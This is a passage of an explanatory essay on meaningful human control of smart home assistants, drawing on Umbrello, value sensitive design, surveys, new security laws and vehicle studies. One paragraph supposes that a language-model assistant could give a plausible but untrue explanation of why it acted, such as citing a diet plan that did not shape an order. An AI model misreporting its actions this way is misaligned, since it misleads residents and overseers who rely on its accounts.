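1. An online survey gave 126 people hypothetical problems, such as smart windows opening on a freezing night, and asked what information they would need and how they would use it.
2. Two workshops, each with five or six people, drew up requirements and designed prototype screens. One group came from the survey, and the other consisted of computer science students.
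3. A second survey tested the results of the workshops on 56 new people.

Over 80% of the first group were at least somewhat concerned about how smart devices work, and a similar share wanted to know more. Their questions depended on the problem. With the windows, 49% of answers were about why they had opened, and as many were about which data source had triggered them. With a fridge that shared shopping habits with advertisers, 54% were about what information it had sent out, 45% about how other companies used it, and 33% about how to stop this happening again. Norval and Singh report that the workshop findings also seemed to hold for the 56 new participants.

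This supports Umbrello's idea that explanations should vary, but suggests that they should fit the problem as well as the listener. Orange needed to know that someone else had logged in, and his camera had made no decision that needed explaining. Norval and Singh also stress that information should let people act, for example by changing a setting, removing a device or going to court, and that too much information can make a system harder to understand.

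The study is limited because the respondents to its first survey were more technical than most householders, with 45% claiming advanced or expert knowledge, and were reacting to imaginary events. Their answers show what people think would help them, which may differ from what would improve their understanding. Norval and Singh cite an experiment by Yarosh and Zave in which twenty people had to say whether a smart lock with four automatic features would be locked or unlocked in various situations. The participants claimed to understand the lock, but their ideas of how it worked did not match what it did. An explanation that leaves someone feeling well informed may therefore not be enough to meet the tracing condition.

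### Assistants that run on language models

Umbrello admits in passing that even designers do not always know what is going on inside the black box. This matters more now than when he wrote, because newer home assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to respond to requests. In an older assistant, a programmer could usually find the rule that made "goodnight" lock the front door. A language model may contain no such rule, and its developers often cannot say exactly why it treated one remark as an instruction and ignored another.

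The tracing condition can still be met, because it requires someone to understand what a system may do and what effects it may have, not the cause of every action. A drunk driver knows enough to be responsible for a crash, even though she does not know which corner she will misjudge. Similarly, a developer who knows that an assistant sometimes misreads requests knows enough to be responsible for letting it unlock doors. The premise that somebody understands the system is therefore plausible for an assistant that controls a few devices its maker has tested. It is more doubtful for one that can operate whatever the household connects to it, because perhaps nobody has considered what those devices could do together.

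Explanations are a bigger problem, because a language model's explanation may be plausible without being true. The model can easily explain the same event in one way to a child and in another to an engineer, which is what Umbrello asks for. But if Mary asked about the broccoli, the assistant might cite her diet plan whether or not the plan had influenced the order, and she would have no way to tell. A plain record of which request or sensor reading came before each action would be more reliable, and it is close to what Norval and Singh's respondents wanted to know about the windows.

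Makers can also have an assistant ask residents before it spends money or opens a door, and let them undo its actions. Umbrello's account does not require either measure. But if nobody can say why an assistant did something, being able to stop or reverse the action will probably protect a household better than an explanation would.

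## Turning values into design requirements

Value sensitive design, the method Umbrello recommends to designers, dates from the 1990s and is based on the premise that technology is never neutral. For example, a camera that sends every recording to one owner's phone supports that person's security but reduces a nanny's privacy. Designers using the method therefore consider indirect stakeholders as well as direct ones. Mary and the designers of her assistant are direct stakeholders, while her neighbours and visitors are indirect stakeholders. Umbrello also includes the environment and other animals, so the assistant's energy use matters even if Mary doesn't care about it.

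Designers carry out three kinds of investigation. For a home assistant they might look like this:

- In the conceptual investigation, the team reads the relevant philosophy and social science, lists the people affected, and works out which values are probably at stake and where they conflict.
- In the empirical investigation, it uses surveys and interviews to find out whether Mary, her neighbours and her visitors actually hold those values, and what they mean by them.
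- In the technical investigation, it examines what the technology allows, such as how much of Mary's shopping history the assistant needs in order to restock the fridge.

The team then repeats the cycle. If the neighbours turn out to mind the bass more than the volume, the team has to revise its idea of "quiet", and the engineers have to check whether the speaker can limit bass separately. Umbrello's paper does only the conceptual part.

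### Value hierarchies

Umbrello uses the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's **value hierarchy** to turn values into something an engineer can build. The diagram has a general value at the top, norms in the middle and concrete design requirements at the bottom. A norm can be an instruction such as "maximize security", or a law or policy guideline. Norms vary between cultures and places, so the same value may lead to different products in different countries. Designers can also work upwards, asking what each requirement is for.

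In Umbrello's main example, the value is efficiency, which was Mary's reason for buying the assistant, and the norm is "maximize autonomy". He adds that the norm could instead be a legal one that requires non-proprietary programming interfaces so that different systems can work together. He thinks this would also make it easier to find the cause when something goes wrong.

It is unclear whose autonomy designers should maximize. They might let the assistant restock the fridge without asking if the goal is its autonomy, but make it ask Mary first if the goal is hers. Umbrello probably means the assistant's, since he mostly uses the word for machines, but he also lists autonomy among the human values that smart homes affect. The hierarchy does help designers notice this ambiguity, which is hard to miss once they have to write the requirements.

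His other example is Orange's camera. Working down, it goes roughly like this:

- The value is security, with data privacy as another value to protect.
- The norms are state and federal laws that protect both.
- The requirement is two-factor login, which the device prompts the owner to turn on during installation, with a short explanation of its purpose and of the risks of an ordinary login.

Umbrello says that other requirements might achieve the same ends more practically. Choosing between them takes evidence from outside the hierarchy, because the same value and norms can support different requirements. For example, they support both prompting Ring's customers to use two-factor login, which would presumably have persuaded more of them to use it, and making it mandatory, as Ring eventually did.

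Working upwards from a requirement can reveal other values it affects. Two-factor login serves security and privacy by keeping strangers out, but it can also tie an account to whoever holds the phone that receives the code. That would give Heather, in the Taiwanese study, one more reason to need her husband's phone. So the requirement also affects fairness between residents, which a designer who started from security could easily overlook. One remedy would be to give each adult a separate login.

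### What the law now requires

Umbrello didn't say which laws should supply the norms for Orange's camera, but legislators have since written some suitable ones. Since 29 April 2024, UK security rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have required makers of connected consumer products to ensure that each password is unique to the product or chosen by the user. Makers must also publish a way to report security problems and say how long they will provide security updates. The rules do not require two-factor login, and they set no minimum strength for passwords that users choose, so "abcd1234" would apparently still be allowed.

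The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, is more demanding. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. They will have to assess each product's security risks, make it secure by default, protect it against unauthorised access, ensure that it reports possible intrusions, and tell users how to set it up and use it securely. The Act classes home security cameras, smart locks and general-purpose home assistants as "important" products, which face stricter checks.

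This covers much of what Umbrello wanted from Ring. The duty to report intrusions addresses the missing warnings, and the duty to instruct users covers part of the explanation he wanted at installation. The compulsory risk assessment should help with the tracing condition, because it requires someone at the company to think about what could go wrong.

Neither law specifically requires two-factor login or explanations that suit the user's level of knowledge. The laws also do little to meet the tracking condition beyond keeping intruders out. An assistant could comply with both and still buy too much broccoli. Security rules also offer little protection against someone who uses a valid login to spy on the rest of the household, because that person is not an intruder in the ordinary sense.

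### Whose values count

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design had no clear way to identify stakeholders and no ethical theory for weighing conflicting values. She also warned against inferring what designers ought to do from what people value. Even if most homeowners are happy to film their cleaner, that doesn't make it right. Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons raises a similar problem for the tracking condition.

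Defenders have a reasonable answer about stakeholders. *About VSD*, a web page by developers of the method, describes tokens that help designers identify direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders and the relationships between them. It also commits the method to "progress (not perfection)", and Umbrello likewise says that designers should not expect to account for every value. But this doesn't help much with conflicts between values, because designers can't tell whether a change is progress if they can't say which of two values matters more in a given case.

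Umbrello offers a better reply in his doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021). One of its papers, written with van de Poel, adapts the method to AI. They use the "AI for Social Good" principles as norms, which gives designers an ethical starting point that does not depend on what stakeholders want. They also separate the values a design should promote from those it must respect. For Mary's assistant, efficiency might be a value to promote and her neighbours' privacy a value to respect. This distinction rules out some bad trade-offs, but it does not settle conflicts between two values that a design must respect, such as a child's safety and a child's privacy.

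Such conflicts came up repeatedly in *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance*, an interview study of home cameras by Wong, Valdez and colleagues (2023). The study offers the kind of empirical investigation that Umbrello's paper lacks, though it did not test his proposal. The team created a workbook of nine illustrated scenarios, three about parents and children, three about landlords and tenants, and three about residents and domestic workers. In one, a camera catches teenagers who are out after curfew. In another, cameras and microphones help a landlord enforce every term of a lease. In a third, a camera assesses a nanny's mood. The team deliberately made the scenarios ethically ambiguous. In 2021 they showed them to 14 American adults who had used or lived with smart devices, in video interviews lasting 60 to 90 minutes, and never prompted them to talk about privacy or any other value.

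Participants brought up privacy, autonomy, physical safety, property rights, trust and fairness, and rarely considered any of these alone. One mother liked the idea of watching her children remotely but could see that teenagers might hate it. She proposed checking the camera only if she heard that something was wrong. She also thought a landlord's property rights could justify the lease enforcer, but a former landlord said it "crosses the line" because landlords normally enforce such terms loosely. A designer who put only "security" at the top of a hierarchy would have missed most of these disagreements.

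Some participants also proposed design requirements. One suggested using a door sensor instead of a camera to confirm that a pet sitter had arrived. Another suggested giving landlords a noise meter that did not record conversations. This is encouraging for value sensitive design, because it suggests that ordinary people can help with the requirements as well as the values.

Wong and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise. Few participants had done domestic work, and the team could not interview anyone under 18, so young adults living with their parents stood in for children. The scenarios all concerned surveillance, which may have encouraged people to talk about privacy. The study is good evidence that these values matter to some people and can conflict, but it does not show how common each view is.

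Designers also can't ask people about uses that nobody has thought of yet. In the curfew scenario, a camera designed to keep out intruders is used to stop children from leaving. A team that had consulted only homeowners worried about burglars would have interviewed the wrong people for this use. The use and setting of a product are often unclear when a project starts, which makes it difficult to say what a value like safety requires.

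Machine learning makes this worse, because a system that adapts after sale may lose values that its designers built into it. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want designers to monitor a product throughout its life and redesign it if necessary. This is sensible, but to check whether a home assistant still respects a family's privacy, the company may need to collect more data about the family.

### Does the method secure control?

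Umbrello recommends value sensitive design mainly for the tracking condition, which he considers the more difficult of the two. His reasoning seems to be:

1. Value sensitive design identifies the values of the people a system affects.
2. Designers turn those values into requirements.
3. A system that meets the requirements will respond to the relevant human reasons.
4. So the system will satisfy the tracking condition.

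Premise 3 is the weak point. Values are general, but the tracking condition concerns the reasons that apply in particular circumstances. A team could discover that Mary values thrift, require the assistant to look for bulk discounts, and still leave her with three heads of broccoli the day before her holiday. Under the 2018 definition that Umbrello quotes, a system should also respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Careful design makes this more likely, but only tests of the finished product can demonstrate it.

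The method may be more useful for the tracing condition, which Umbrello treats as easier. A written value hierarchy records why the designers made each choice, so it can help an investigator find the people responsible. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) recommend value hierarchies largely for this reason.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft team that includes van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, cite Umbrello's paper as an application to smart homes. They wanted to give engineers something more concrete than the two conditions, and proposed four properties that a system should have. They illustrate them with automated cars and hiring software, but each has a plausible equivalent in the home:

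- The system has an explicit domain that sets out what it *ought* to do as well as what it can do, and it stays within that domain. Mary's speaker can play at full volume at midnight, but it should not.
- People and the system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. This property is missing if Mary believes that the assistant checks her calendar before shopping and it does not.
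- The people responsible have enough ability and authority to control the system. A help-desk worker who must answer for a faulty lock needs some way to correct it.
- Each of the system's actions has an explicit link to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility. If a heater switches off in a cold flat, an investigator should be able to find out who chose that rule.

The team considers all four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and they admit they can't say in general how much of each is enough.

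They are stricter than Umbrello about the power to intervene. He allows, in principle, an assistant that nobody could stop. Such an assistant would probably fail their test, because they want responsible people to have a reasonable way to overrule the system. Otherwise, people could become scapegoats for a system they had no power to influence. They do not say that the user must have this power, so it might be enough for a company's engineer to have it. Umbrello could reply that designers exercise their power in advance, when they decide how the assistant will behave. That reply works well for a simple thermostat, but much less well for an assistant that keeps learning after its designers have finished.

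### Testing control in practice

Umbrello offers no real case study, but research on cars has gone further, and Suryana's dissertation on automated vehicles shows what testing can involve. One part uses existing interviews with 99 drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot or its more advanced Full Self-Driving Beta. To assess tracking, Suryana compared drivers' accounts of safety features, such as automatic braking, with Tesla's specifications, and examined whether drivers felt safe and trusted the car. To assess tracing, Suryana examined whether drivers stayed alert, could take corrective action and accepted responsibility. The results were mixed, as drivers felt more responsible and more ready to intervene when they sensed danger than when the journey was uneventful.

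In another part, 24 people used a driving simulator to overtake slower traffic on a rural road. During each automated trial, the car failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, driver and car both applied force to the wheel. In the other, the car steered unless the driver pushed hard enough to take over. Participants then rated statements based on three of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' four properties. When they shared the steering, they reported more control, a better understanding of the car and a stronger sense of working with it, but not significantly more responsibility. Oddly, people who intervened later tended to feel more in control.

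Suryana concludes that data on drivers' behaviour can provide some evidence about tracking but are not enough on their own to infer tracing. The same is probably true at home. A manufacturer that sees from its logs that Mary never cancels an order cannot tell whether she understands the assistant, has given up on it or has stopped looking. The interviews also support Umbrello's view that control should not depend entirely on the user. If drivers' vigilance lapses when their own lives are at stake, few residents will carefully supervise a thermostat. Suryana likewise wants drivers, developers and regulators to share responsibility.

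The dissertation also tries an alternative to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules for handling conflicts. It scores the car's possible paths by how well each serves the reasons of everyone involved, and penalises any solution that gives one person's reasons no weight. A water heater that worked this way could not simply ignore Ashley in favour of Brandon. Somebody would still have to choose the weights, and Suryana accepts that this takes normative judgement. The method has so far been tested only on a fairly simple overtaking scenario, and the reasons it uses came mainly from experts in Western countries.

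Umbrello's later work has mostly moved away from the home. He and van de Poel illustrate their adapted method with a Covid-19 contact-tracing app, and his dissertation, which includes the smart home paper, is mainly about autonomous weapons. In the dissertation he combines control through design with operational control, which for weapons includes the planning and decisions before a mission. A household has nothing like a military chain of command, so control there has to depend more on design.

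No published work appears to describe anyone using Umbrello's approach to design a real home product. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews defence, automated driving and healthcare as the fields where work on meaningful human control is most advanced. Calvert finds that even for these safety-critical systems, the concept does not yet give engineers enough explicit guidance.
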